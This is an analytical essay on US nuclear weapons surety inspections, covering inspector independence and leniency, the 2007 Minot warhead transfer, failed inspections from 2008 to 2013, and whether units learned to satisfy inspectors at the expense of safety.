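*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, 2017) examines what happens to patients while inspectors are in the hospital. It uses 2008 to 2012 records from 1,984 hospitals, covering older and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program, and compares about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

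The 30-day death rate was 7.03 percent for patients admitted during inspection weeks and 7.21 percent for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions, and it disappeared after the inspectors left. The rate fell more at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. The overall effect is small, and its confidence interval (0.01 to 0.22 points) nearly includes zero. But when the researchers randomly reshuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the resulting changes.

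It isn't clear what the staff did differently, since the study found no significant change in infections or in its other measures of safety. But these inspections were unannounced, so weeks of preparation can't explain the improvement. Most likely, the staff were more careful because inspectors were there. A surprise inspection keeps a unit from preparing, but inspectors still see it perform somewhat better than it does when they are away.

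### When a predictable test works better

The economist Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that secrecy can backfire when checks are rare and penalties are low. In his example, if police patrols are few and the fine is small, drivers who don't know where the patrols are will speed everywhere. If the police announce the locations, drivers will at least slow down there. If patrols are common or the fine is large, secrecy is better, because drivers will slow down on every road.

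The same reasoning applies to a unit with ten rules, each taking an hour to follow, and inspectors who can check only two. If being caught breaking a rule is as bad as losing three hours, the expected loss from breaking one under secret checks is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 hours. That is less than the hour saved, so a purely self-interested crew would break all ten. If the inspectors announced the two rules in advance, the crew would follow those two. If being caught is instead as bad as losing ten hours, the expected loss under secret checks rises to two hours, and the crew would follow all ten rules. Announcing the two would then make compliance worse, because the crew would follow only those.

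This argument seems to favor surprise inspections in most nuclear work. If an inspection comes every eighteen months, or about 550 days, and only its first day is a surprise, a crew has a 1 in 550 chance of being caught on any given day. A shortcut that saves five minutes a day is then worth taking only if the penalty for being caught is lighter than about 46 hours of extra work. Losing a certification and retraining would probably be worse than that. But the argument is weaker where the penalty falls mainly on the wing commander while the crew saves the time, and someone at the end of a night shift may not weigh the risk at all.

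Lazear also thought that announcing the content of a test suits people who find learning hard, because otherwise they may not study at all. This supports the Air Force's practice of writing detailed criteria before a unit's initial inspection, when crews are still learning the work. An experienced wing already knows the rules, so there is less reason to tell it which ones inspectors will check or when they will come.

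## Who checks the inspectors?

An inspector who sees a fault has to decide whether to write it up and how serious to call it. For an Air Force wing, the people who make these decisions work for the commander of its major command, who is also responsible for the wing. A failed inspection reflects badly on that commander, so the inspector general (IG) may feel some pressure to be lenient.

Some evidence suggests that inspectors grade leniently. They passed 20 of 21 units after the August 2007 incident, but a Defense Threat Reduction Agency team that took part in the inspections considered five of the 21 unsatisfactory, according to the Defense Science Board's 2008 report. The team's view didn't change the ratings, so at least four units passed that it thought should have failed. The team may have been too strict, but the board found 20 passes hard to believe. Its own task force had seen confusion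 and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after the incident.

The board still wanted the major commands to stay in charge of inspections. The Air Force was considering moving all its nuclear inspectors into the Air Force Inspection Agency, hoping to make inspections more competent, consistent and objective. The board didn't assess the whole proposal, but it warned that inspectors need the authority of the head of the major command behind them. That authority makes a wing take the findings seriously and keeps the command's staff involved in fixing the problems.

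### From second inspector to overseer

The Pentagon used to rely on a second set of inspectors in addition to the services' own. Under the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's predecessor inspected 20 to 25 percent of nuclear units each year. If the agency and a service disagreed about what national policy meant, either could ask the Joint Staff to clarify it.

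By 2008 the agency was supposed to inspect each unit only once every five years, at the same time as the service. In the Air Force, the two teams watched the same crews do the same tasks and wrote separate reports. Only the service's report determined the rating, which didn't change even if the teams later resolved their differences. The Defense Science Board found that years of these inspections had done little to improve the Air Force's inspectors. The inspections also produced few useful trends. With only three bomber wings and three missile wings left, inspecting each wing once every five years meant about one inspection a year.

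The agency's reports also didn't reach senior leaders. Lower-level officials reviewed them and passed problems upward case by case, which the board said had seriously compromised the inspection system.

In the Navy's simpler arrangement, the agency's team and the Navy's agreed beforehand which functions each would inspect, and they put their findings in one report. The board saw no reason to change this. The arrangement avoided competing verdicts on the same work, but nobody gave a second opinion on the functions the Navy team inspected.

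For the Air Force, the board considered four options:

1. keep the overlapping inspections, but hold them every three years;
2. have the agency lead an independent inspection every three years, in place of every other Air Force inspection;
3. have the agency check the quality of the Air Force team's work at every inspection, and inspect units itself only in areas chosen by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
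4. alternate between checking the Air Force team and leading an independent inspection.

The board chose to have the agency check the Air Force's inspectors at every inspection. The board thought independent inspections by the agency would give a more objective view of the wings but do little to improve the Air Force's teams. If the agency alternated between checking the teams and doing its own inspections, Air Force teams would lead a full inspection only every 36 months, and the agency would check their work half as often. The board estimated that checking every inspection would take tens of extra people.

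The change came sometime after December 2008. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), at least as amended in 2022, makes the agency responsible for overseeing inspections and doesn't mention inspecting units.

The board's choice had a disadvantage, because the best evidence of lenient grading had come from two teams judging the same units. Overseers can still report that an IG's team was too easy on a crew, but unless they also rate the unit, senior officials have no second rating to compare with the first. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction may have partly reversed that choice, because it adds "monitor inspections" to the agency's duties. It doesn't define the term, so it isn't clear whether the agency again inspects units directly.

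### Inspector training and disputes about the rules

Some bad grading probably came more from inexperience than from loyalty. In 2008, according to the Defense Science Board, the Air Force had no formal requirements for joining an inspection team and no formal inspector training. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran the only available course, which had held its first class that April. The nuclear commands differed considerably in how they picked inspectors. The Air Force Inspection Agency was supposed to hold a conference on the inspection process every six months but had held only one in two years.

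The rules also left a lot to interpretation. In the early 1990s the Air Force replaced its "regulations" with "instructions", and inspectors and units widely complained that the manuals became less definite at about the same time. They thought the Air Force now wanted to say what a unit should achieve and let the unit work out how. This led to long and often unproductive disputes between inspectors and the supervisors of the work they inspected. Inspectors also disagreed among themselves.

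Suppose a manual requires a crew to secure a training bomb to its trailer but doesn't say how many straps to use. An inspector who learned the job with four straps sees a crew use two, and the supervisor argues that two are enough. Even if they settle it, an inspector at the next wing may decide the other way. The board thought this flexibility might suit other fields but was wrong for nuclear weapons.

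Navy inspectors had less discretion, because they had to support every finding with a specific reference to a Navy instruction or manual. Sailors of all ranks interviewed by the board's task force agreed that the inspections were effective and the inspectors well qualified. But requiring a reference for every finding may prevent inspectors from recording a danger that no manual covers.

The board asked the Air Force to write clearer rules and set common standards for inspectors, including a requirement that they have had at least one previous assignment working with nuclear weapons. It also wanted the Air Force to stop suggesting that inspectors should educate or mentor the people they inspect, because that role could make inspectors too sympathetic.

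The Air Force Inspection Agency held its first course for nuclear surety inspectors on February 2–6, 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 18 people attended, from the agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the nuclear commands. Many wanted the course to include a real inspection dilemma to discuss and resolve as a group. This could help with the disputes, since inspectors who have worked through the same hard cases are more likely to judge them alike.

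Training now comes from several levels. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversees the training of every nuclear weapons technical inspector in the department, according to its *Nuclear Enterprise Directorate* web page. Under the Department of the Air Force's 2023 rules, the Inspection Agency runs the Air Force's nuclear inspector course, and the major commands develop their own training and certification programs as required. Contractors can advise inspectors, but they can't serve as inspectors or decide what to sample, how serious a deficiency is, or what grade to give.

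### The core team

Inspectors need practice as well as a course in the rules. A command that inspects three wings every 18 months does only two wing inspections a year, so its inspectors have few chances to compare one wing with another. In July 2009 the Air Force Inspection Agency announced a core team of nuclear inspectors who would join inspections of all the nuclear commands. The Air Force expected them to help with 10 to 14 inspections a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Checks Get New Team*.

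The team started with four members and was due to grow to 20. Even then, it would have been less than a third the size of the inspection teams the Air Force was sending to a wing at the time.

The core team also had limited authority. According to the Air Force's announcement, published by Scott Air Force Base, the core team's members would work under the major command's team chief, and the Inspection Agency would provide the deputy. The team chief would still decide the grade and complete the report to the head of the command, so a deputy could object to a lenient grade but couldn't overrule the chief.

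An Air Force task force recommended the core team in October 2008, and Secretary Michael Donley approved it in March 2009, according to DefenceTalk's *Air Force Officials Establish Core Team for Nuclear Surety Inspections* (2009). In the fall of 2008, the Air Force was also considering a full merger of its inspection teams. The core team looks like a compromise, since the Inspection Agency got its own people onto the inspection teams but the commands kept control of the grades.

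### What happens in an oversight inspection

The Inspection Agency also conducts oversight inspections of the IG's team. According to the Department of the Air Force's 2023 rules, the purpose of this oversight is to independently validate inspections and make them more consistent across commands.

Before the inspection, the IG gives the overseers the draft schedule, the list of approved simulations and the inspectors' qualifications. During the inspection, the overseers can attend the team's daily meetings and the sessions where the team decides which deficiencies are valid. The IG also has to tell them about any potential critical deficiency. If the IG does so promptly, they can learn of a serious finding before the team can tone it down.

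The overseers don't rate the IG's team. They sort their findings into six areas:

| Area | Examples of what overseers check |
|---|---|
| Planning | Whether exercises are realistic and the IG approved simulations properly |
| Execution | Whether inspectors control exercises well and manage risks |
| Quality | Whether inspectors have completed and documented their training |
| Standardization | Whether inspectors know the rules and choose people at random |
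| Objectivity | How the team reaches its decisions and scores the unit |
| Thoroughness | Whether the team records repeat deficiencies and follows up serious ones |

If inspectors do something that could invalidate the results, the overseers must tell the team chief immediately. They can intervene in the inspection only for reasons such as safety or security, and normally only if the IG's team has failed to act.

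Afterward the overseers write their own report without the IG's team. It goes through the Air Force's inspector general to the head of the major command and the command's IG. Under the chapter on oversight, the overseers can't change a wing's grade. If they think a wing that passed should have failed, their report goes to the head of that wing's command, but the Air Force's inspector general also sees it and can order another inspection.

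The Inspection Agency aims to oversee each major command's team at least once every 24 to 36 months. If a command inspected six wings every two years, the agency could meet this goal by observing only one of the six inspections. It chooses which inspections and graded areas to watch according to risk. The agency also considers scheduling its visits to coincide with those of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which may reduce disruption for the wing but leaves fewer inspections with any overseers.

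The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's overseers meet with the IG's team throughout an inspection to discuss possible deficiencies. The major commands respond to the agency's findings about their inspectors at an annual symposium, unless directed to respond sooner. A command could therefore take nearly a year to respond to a finding made just after one symposium, while the same inspectors visited other wings.

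### How independent are the overseers?

The Inspection Agency's overseers work for the Air Force, though not for the commander whose wing is under inspection. They send their reports to the service's inspector general, who answers to its civilian and military leaders. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency is more independent because it is outside the Air Force. Its director answers to the assistant secretary of defense who handles nuclear matters and, above that official, to the under secretary for acquisition.

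Both agencies also have a stake in the work they oversee. The Inspection Agency supplies the deputy chief and some of the inspectors for teams that it later assesses. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversees inspectors' training and then judges their performance. According to its slides for industry (Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 2023), the directorate that oversees inspections also had assistance visits for the personnel reliability program among its functions. Staff who had advised a unit on its program might be reluctant to accept that inspectors should have marked it down. Using different people for oversight would help, but the Air Force's chapter on oversight doesn't require the Inspection Agency to do so.

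Another limitation is that inspectors and their overseers work from the same rules. Overseers check whether inspectors followed the Chairman's instruction, which can catch an inspector who grades too generously but is less likely to reveal a problem with the inspection itself. In 2008 the Defense Science Board considered the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's inspectors more objective than the Air Force's, but found that they had done little to identify systemic problems in the units.

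Retired General Larry Welch, who led the board's investigation, told senators that the scope of the inspections was "too thin". *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying that the scope had narrowed until inspections didn't really demonstrate operational readiness. An overseer who checks only whether an inspection team followed its plan would not notice that the plan was inadequate.

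The inspectors and the people they inspect also tend to have similar careers. The Air Force chose the core team for its members' experience and performance in nuclear work, and overseers presumably need a similar background. The Air Force has so few nuclear wings that an inspector may later work for someone whose unit they once graded. This overlap is hard to avoid, because a person who has never handled nuclear weapons would miss many problems.

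Even the Defense Science Board's task force had ties to the organizations it was assessing, though its recommendation may well have been right. Welch was a former Air Force chief of staff, and the executive secretary worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which would gain staff under the recommendation.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) looked at whether officials act on such advice. It recommended that the under secretary for acquisition document what had been done about the task force's recommendations. It also wanted the under secretaries and the Chairman to track deficiencies found in internal and external reports. This is mainly about follow-up, not the quality of inspections, but it suggests that the department may have had trouble showing which recommendations it had carried out.

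### What outsiders lost in 2017

Before the Air Force classified inspection grades, outsiders could sometimes check whether grading looked plausible. The Washington Times (2009) reported that five of the Air Force's 22 surety inspections in 2008 ended in failing grades, the fourth time since 1992 that it had issued at least five. The Defense Science Board had counted only one failure up to April 2008. If both counts cover the same kinds of inspection, at least four of the five failures came after that month. Units may have gotten worse within a few months, but stricter grading seems more likely.

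Even then the public record was incomplete, because wings could announce their successes and withhold other results. When Barksdale publicized a nine-day inspection of its 2nd Bomb Wing, nobody said outright whether the wing had passed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomb Wing Undergoes Nuclear Inspection*.

The Federation of American Scientists reported that, since the Chairman revised the inspection instruction in 2017, the Air Force has classified the grades as at least "Confidential", the lowest of the three main levels. The Air Force's worry about revealing vulnerabilities is easier to understand for failures than for passes. But classifying only the failures wouldn't work, because if every wing that passed could announce its result, people could infer that the wings that said nothing had failed.

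The Air Force could instead publish a yearly count of passes and failures, after a delay and without naming the wings. The count would probably be of little use to an attacker, but it would show whether passes had again become suspiciously common.

People can still request inspection records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of the Air Force handles requests about nuclear inspections according to the Chairman's instruction and consults the Joint Staff before releasing a report. Because that instruction isn't public, requesters can't read all the rules that apply to their requests.

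Government officials still see the results. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the Chairman gives the final inspection reports to the assistant secretary who handles nuclear matters. When directed, the assistant secretary also prepares annual reports on nuclear surety for the President or Congress. The instruction doesn't specify whether those reports must include the number of failed inspections.

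## What have failed inspections revealed, and what have passed ones missed?

Most publicly known failures date from 2008 to 2013, when the Air Force still announced them. The announcements usually named the areas in which a unit fell short, but not what its people had done wrong. The Pentagon decided in 2017 to withhold results department-wide, so outsiders may no longer learn even that a wing failed.

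Much more is public about a mistake that inspections didn't prevent. In August 2007, a bomber wing that had passed its latest nuclear surety inspection unknowingly let six nuclear warheads leave Minot, North Dakota. Official reviews later identified who had skipped which check.

### Failures from 2008 to 2013

| Unit and date | Reported problem | Certification | Re-inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th Bomb Wing, Minot, May 2008 | Security, logistics movement | Kept | Summer 2008 |
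| 341st Missile Wing, Malmstrom, Montana, November 2008 | "Limited" deficiencies | No loss announced | Passed, February 2009 |
| 90th Missile Wing, F.E. Warren, Wyoming, December 2008 | Not specified | Kept | Passed, March 2009 |
| 377th Air Base Wing and 498th Nuclear Systems Wing, Kirtland, New Mexico, November 2009 | Maintenance, security | No loss announced | Due by February 2010 |
| 341st Missile Wing, Malmstrom, August 2013 | Errors in one exercise | No loss announced | Due within 90 days |

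The list isn't complete. The Washington Times counted five failing grades in 2008, and only three of the cases above are from that year.

Minot's inspection was unusually large. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008), more than 140 inspectors from five organizations spent nearly ten days there. The release listed deficiencies in two areas, praised 86 people and 30 teams, and didn't give an overall grade. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited news reports that the wing had received unsatisfactory grades, at least for security, after breakdowns in mock attacks. A spokeswoman for the wing said it needed to improve "training and discipline". The wing had lost its certification over the 2007 flight and regained it only two months before the inspection.

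The Air Force News Service's *Nuclear surety inspection completed at 90th Space Wing* (2008) gave the grade as "unsatisfactory" but didn't name any area at fault. More than 100 inspectors took part in the inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the command sent about 12 inspectors for three days for the re-inspection in March, and that the wing passed. Twelve people can check whether a wing has fixed a known list of faults, but their "satisfactory" rating is weak evidence about everything else the wing does.

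Malmstrom's first failure drew a similar response, a limited re-inspection that the wing passed on February 4–9, 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At Kirtland, inspectors found "significant deficiencies" in both wings during a six-day visit but also recognized 12 people and five teams for superior work, according to the magazine's *Improvements Needed*.

Malmstrom's second failure is the clearest example of a unit failing a whole inspection because of one fault. The wing was responsible for 150 of the country's 450 land-based missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the wing's command as saying that "tactical-level errors" in one of several exercises had made the entire inspection unsatisfactory. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who headed the command, told the Associated Press that a team of "relatively low-ranking" airmen had failed the exercise and that none of them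 belonged to a missile launch crew. He wouldn't identify the exercise, for security reasons, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear “Surety” Inspection Failure at USAF Site*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the fault was.

### How six warheads left Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was flying old cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale, Louisiana, after removing their warheads. A B-52 bomber carries six of these missiles on a rack, called a pylon, under each wing. On August 30, a B-52 flew to Barksdale with warheads still in all six missiles on one pylon.

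Air Combat Command, which then ran the bombers, appointed Major General Douglas Raaberg to investigate. Raaberg (2007), in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, traced the mistake to a change of plan two weeks earlier, when someone in Minot's munitions squadron replaced one of the two pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. The squadron removed the warheads from the replacement but left those in the original.

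Published accounts disagree about where the squadron recorded the change. Raaberg wrote that it reached the printed weekly schedule but not the informal slides that supervisors worked from, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* says it reached the slides but not the schedule. The handling team still went to fetch the original pylon on the morning of August 29.

Even then, any one of several people could have stopped the move. The following sequence combines Raaberg's findings with the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which sets out the procedures in force at the time:

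1. The handling team had to check every missile in the shelter before doing anything else, by shining a flashlight through a small window and reading the label on the payload. This should take about 45 minutes. The team had the pylon out after 22.
2. The other pylon for the flight had two paper signs marking it as a ferry load. This one had none, and nobody acted on the difference.
3. The drivers had to check the payloads before hooking up the trailers, and neither did. The driver of the other pylon testified that he had been sure it was a ferry load.
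4. A maintenance supervisor heard by phone which pylon the team was fetching and objected that her shop had never prepared it. The deputy head of the handling section promised to call her back. He rang the team, accepted its assurance that the pylon was on the schedule, and never called her.
5. The munitions control center approved the move without looking the pylon up in its tracking software, which showed the warheads. The controller said he had no training in doing this for ferry loads, and his supervisor admitted never having taught it.
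6. At the aircraft, the crew chief had to check the payloads before accepting them, and didn't. The crew that attached the pylons had no duty to check for warheads, only to confirm that the missiles were in their safe setting.
7. The next morning the navigator, who was from Barksdale, checked one missile, on the pylon without warheads. The checklist required a check of every missile on both pylons.

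DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* quotes Major General Richard Newton's summary: "The pylon carrying the wrong weapons was never inspected." After the plane landed at Barksdale, handlers there followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record on the flight, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). Raaberg told the senators that about 25 people had failed to carry out some duty.

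The crew couldn't have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them without knowing they were nuclear. The aircraft also stood on the flight line at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, because nobody thought it was carrying any.

Four groups had to look at the payload at Minot before takeoff, but their checks weren't independent. Everyone believed that the missiles were already empty, so everyone had the same reason not to look, and each group could assume that an earlier one had looked. If the checks had been independent and each group had skipped its own one time in ten, all four would have been skipped together once in 10,000 moves.

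The shortcuts had also begun before the flight. To save time, handlers routinely connected the trailer while the first check was still under way. They had once put placards on several sides of missiles without warheads and orange cones all around them, but by 2007 they marked them with ordinary sheets of paper. The board's task force talked to other crews and found that some didn't think the instruction to "verify" a payload meant they had to look at it.

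### What grades had the two wings received?

Raaberg reviewed both wings' inspections since 1996 and found nothing that pointed to the flight. Minot's bomber wing had passed six surety inspections and earned high marks in all four of its nuclear operational readiness inspections, which test whether a wing can prepare its bombers for war. It had failed one surety inspection, in 2003, for loading a missile improperly. In 2004 it was rated unsatisfactory for its support of the base's missile wing because it had repeatedly supplied an unserviceable tractor for moving nuclear weapons. Raaberg mentions no other failures, so the wing must have passed its most recent surety inspection, in June 2006.

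Barksdale's record was worse. The wing was graded "marginal" in 1999 and failed in 2000 over the handling of equipment. It failed again in 2005, when inspectors found faults in weapons loading and in control of entry to the shelters. They also found that aircrew who weren't certified under the reliability program were handling documents with nuclear codes.

These grades were a poor guide to what happened in 2007, when Minot, the wing with the better record, sent out the warheads and Barksdale found them. Raaberg thought that Barksdale's maintenance staff would easily have caught Minot's scheduling mistake and that Minot's aircrews would have caught the warheads before takeoff. The flight happened to combine the weaker half of each wing, Minot's maintenance staff and Barksdale's aircrews. An inspection of either wing alone couldn't have tested that combination.

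Barksdale's grades may have hidden more serious problems. Raaberg concluded that, apart from two senior leaders, the wing was largely incapable of performing its nuclear mission, though he added that future inspections would have to confirm this. In three years of exercises it had prepared about 60 bombers for nuclear war instead of the required total of almost 200. None of the three crew members he described had ever touched a real cruise missile of the kind they were carrying. Yet the wing had received a "satisfactory" in its last readiness inspection, in 2003. The next was scheduled for April 2008, although inspections were supposed to take place every three years.

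One small check did find the problem. On June 25, 2007, the Minot wing's own quality assurance staff gave a two-person handling crew a no-notice test on entering a shelter and checking missiles, and the crew failed. Nine weeks later, the sergeant from that crew was doing the same job when the team fetched the wrong pylon. Raaberg called this "the only sliver" of a trend he had found.

### Why didn't inspectors see it coming?

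In an October 2007 briefing, the U.S. Air Force called the flight an "isolated incident" but also described an erosion of weapons-handling standards at both bases. Senator John Warner later pointed out that the two conclusions seemed at odds. If crews had skipped checks only once, inspectors could not have known, but the Defense Science Board thought the problems had developed over more than a decade, which would have given inspectors several chances to notice them.

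In its later review of inspections, the Defense Science Board noted that inspectors regularly examined how crews took weapons out of storage, moved them to the aircraft, loaded them and handed them over to the aircrew. In 2007, people skipped checks at these same stages.

The inspections probably missed the problem because crews behaved differently during them. In an inspection, a crew handles a training weapon as if it were real. In August 2007, the crews were doing what they considered routine transport of empty missiles. The same checklist covered nuclear-capable cruise missiles whatever was inside them, but the crews apparently treated the empty ones differently. An inspector who watched only the work that everyone regarded as nuclear would have missed this habit. Commanders had also been able to pick their best people for inspections, according to an Air Force review presented at the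 hearing.

The tasks inspectors set for wings also left gaps. A nuclear operational readiness inspection could involve preparing as few as one aircraft. Major General Polly Peyer, who led the Air Force review, told senators in writing that readiness inspections covered only wartime transport, while surety inspections also covered peacetime transport, such as by cargo plane. A bomber ferrying missiles that were supposed to be empty may have fallen outside both kinds of inspection.

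Warner also asked in writing whether the inspections' failure to show two decades of decline in the nuclear force was an indictment of the inspection system. In a reply printed under Raaberg's name, the Air Force said it was not. It said surety inspections were meant to assess whether a particular unit met the standards, not whether the whole force was in decline, and that they had helped keep attention on nuclear work after the Cold War. Retired General Larry Welch, who chaired the board's task force, replied that inspectors had done what their leaders wanted, but nobody had insisted on inspections demanding enough to uncover the problems.

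Raaberg also told the committee that no deficiency found in earlier inspections had pointed to the flight. This is weak evidence in the inspectors' favor, because their reports wouldn't mention a bad practice they had overlooked for years. The Air Force later listed deficiencies in its inspection processes among the reasons its nuclear culture had eroded, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009).

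### What does a failure mean?

After each failure, the Air Force reassured the public. Officials said that Minot's bomber wing remained "capable and certified". Kowalski said of Malmstrom in 2013 that a failure "doesn't mean the wing isn't able to accomplish its mission" and that the Air Force designs these inspections to be tough to pass. Brigadier General Joseph Reynes, whose inspectors had just been at Minot, said that "anything less than full compliance is unacceptable".

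The argument for such a severe standard is that small breaches are easy to fix before they combine. A missing paper sign or an unread label has no operational effect on most days, but the 2007 flight happened because many such lapses coincided. An inspector who had failed Minot over any one of them in 2006 would have been right, even if the decision seemed pedantic. By this reasoning, the best time to fail an inspection is before a lapse has operational consequences, because the wing can still fix the problem.

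The objection is that a failure is hard to interpret if it isn't clearly connected to danger or permission to operate. Peyer described passing a surety inspection as the basis on which commanders certify their units, yet Minot and F.E. Warren failed and stayed certified. A Minot spokesman also expected no changes among the wing's key personnel. After the flight, by contrast, the wing lost its certification for months, and the Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily decertified 90 people. Officials would probably offer the same reassurances after a failure that did matter, so the public can't use them to judge whether a failure is serious.

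Some arithmetic shows why both sides have a point. Suppose 20 percent of wings are in serious disorder and the rest are basically sound. The table compares a lenient inspection with a severe one. The failure rates in its first two rows are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Lenient | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Wings in disorder that fail | 15% | 90% |
| Sound wings that fail | 2% | 40% |
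| All wings that fail | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that a wing that failed is in disorder | 65% | 36% |
| Chance that a wing that passed is in disorder | 18% | 4% |

Most wings that fail the severe inspection are sound, so a general who says that a failed wing can still do its job will usually be right. But passing the severe inspection is much better evidence that a wing is sound than passing the lenient one, which lowers the chance of disorder only from 20 to 18 percent. For nuclear weapons, a pass that people can rely on is probably worth the false alarms.

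The drawback is that someone has to investigate each failure to learn whether it was serious or harmless. The commander of a major command can do this from the inspectors' full report, which lists the faults, but the public can't. A commander who has seen several harmless failures may also stop looking carefully at the next one.

### Stricter inspectors or worse units?

In the example above, the share of wings that fail rises from 5 to 50 percent even though the wings don't change. Something similar may have happened in 2008. Inspectors passed nearly every unit in the months after the flight and then failed Minot's bomber wing and two of the three missile wings within eight months.

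There is good evidence that inspections became stricter. After the failure at F.E. Warren, the Air Force News Service reported that the Air Force's two top leaders had increased the "intensity, depth and rigor" of all inspections. The teams at Minot and F.E. Warren were also larger than the usual 65 to 80 inspectors.

According to Raaberg's list of earlier grades, the two bomber wings failed three surety inspections between 1996 and 2007, Barksdale in 2000 and 2005 and Minot in 2003. All three were joint inspections, in which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency took part alongside the Air Force. This fits the idea that the result depended a good deal on who was inspecting, though three cases are too few to prove much, and joint inspections may simply have been more thorough.

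The weaknesses that inspectors found in 2008 may have been there for years. If so, the earlier passes were too generous, and the wings hadn't become worse. The agency's inspectors had disagreed with several of those passes at the time. Later assessments were more favorable. In April 2011, the Defense Science Board wrote that leaders could have "high confidence" in the nuclear forces, with few exceptions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A follow-on report found "important improvements" in the inspections themselves, according to the magazine's *Bottom Line*.

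Even a complete set of overall grades wouldn't show how much of the change in 2008 came from the wings and how much from the inspectors. The Air Force could have separated the two explanations by having one team grade the same wing under both the old and new standards, or by publishing how many deficiencies of each kind inspectors found each year.

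## Do units learn to pass inspections instead of staying safe?

After the 2007 flight from Minot and the discovery in 2008 that nuclear-related parts had gone to Taiwan by mistake, the Air Force inspected its nuclear wings more strictly and more often. By 2011, Pentagon advisers were warning that some wings had begun to focus on satisfying inspectors at the expense of the mission.

The critics say a failed inspection can damage a commander's career, so the commander has people spend their time on whatever inspectors grade. Admitting a mistake can lower the grade, so people hide their mistakes. Eventually, the critics say, a unit can earn good grades without being safe, so the grades are no longer good evidence of safety.

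Suppose a security squadron has one free afternoon before an inspection. It can practice retaking a storage building, or it can check that every page in its reliability files has a signature. If inspectors are certain to open the files but may stage their attack somewhere else, checking the files is better for the squadron's grade, even though the practice would probably do more for safety.

There is good evidence that nuclear units moved their effort toward inspections and that some people hid their errors. It is less clear that the grades stopped measuring safety.

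### Where the time went

For its 2011 assessment, the Defense Science Board visited four of the six bomber and missile wings and talked to the commanders of the other two. At Minot, which has one wing of each kind, it counted the days taken up by inspections, large exercises and important visitors. The base had only 65 days free of these in 2009, including weekends and holidays, and 25 in the first eight months of 2010. The occupied days include visits by members of Congress, so inspections account for only some of them.

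Units complained that they lacked the time and people to fix what inspectors found. The same people had to prepare for an inspection, take part in it and then correct the faults, often with the next inspection already approaching. The board saw evidence that the complaint was justified. It also found that inspections disrupted B-52 maintenance while the wings were short of experienced crew chiefs. Nearly 48 percent of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them.

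The inspection teams could be very large compared with the units. In Europe, 80 to 90 inspectors commonly examined a munitions squadron of fewer than 150 people, and eight or ten of them might watch two technicians at work. Getting such a group into an aircraft shelter could take an hour and a half. Several technicians complained that inspectors who were distracted and missed a step refused to accept that anyone had done it. At least one unit failed an NSI for this reason.

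Some of what inspectors checked had little to do with weapons. One supply group in Utah had to keep two years of paper printouts, about 400,000 pages a quarter, although it had the same information electronically. Logistics inspectors checked that all eight quarters were there.

The board concluded that satisfying an NSI team could "supplant, or at least compete with" a focus on readiness. It recommended returning to one NSI every 18 months, using smaller teams, and holding one readiness inspection in the same period. Headquarters would re-inspect a wing only after an unsatisfactory rating or a significant negative trend, and the wing commander would be responsible for fixing everything else.

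These figures show how much work the inspections caused, but not whether the inspections made the wings less safe. Hans Kristensen pointed out in *Defense Science Board: Air Force Nuclear Management Needs Improvements* that the board gave no details of how the units' proficiency had changed. The board did think the forces had become more disciplined during the same two years.

The complaints returned in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an external review of the nuclear forces. Retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey led the external review. They found that units had come to behave as if "inspection is the mission" (Department of Defense, 2014, draft dated June 2014). A missile maintenance unit at the Navy's base in Bangor, Washington, had recorded 100 outside inspections in a year. At Minot's missile wing, inspections and the exercises that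 prepared for them took up more than 100 days of 2013. Some units described their daily focus to the reviewers in terms of what inspectors checked.

Welch and Harvey wanted inspectors to report on headquarters as well as on the unit, including whether headquarters was making the unit's work harder. This would help with faults that a wing can't fix itself, such as a shortage of parts.

Welch also chaired the board's task force in 2008 and 2011, so these reports aren't independent of one another. In 2008 he told senators that inspections were too thin. That is consistent with his later complaint, because a service can send more inspectors more often without checking anything new.

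### Perfect records

The personnel reliability program is the best example of units shifting their effort to what inspectors grade. The Pentagon asked commanders to make sure there was no reasonable doubt about a person's reliability. When the Defense Science Board asked commanders what the standard was, none quoted this one, and in practice they were trying to remove all doubt.

The board blamed this partly on vague rules and on units learning from one another's inspections. If an inspector criticized one wing's records, other wings read the report and changed their own records as a precaution. The inspector's opinion then became, in effect, a new requirement. Units spent thousands of hours on records that went beyond the official standard.

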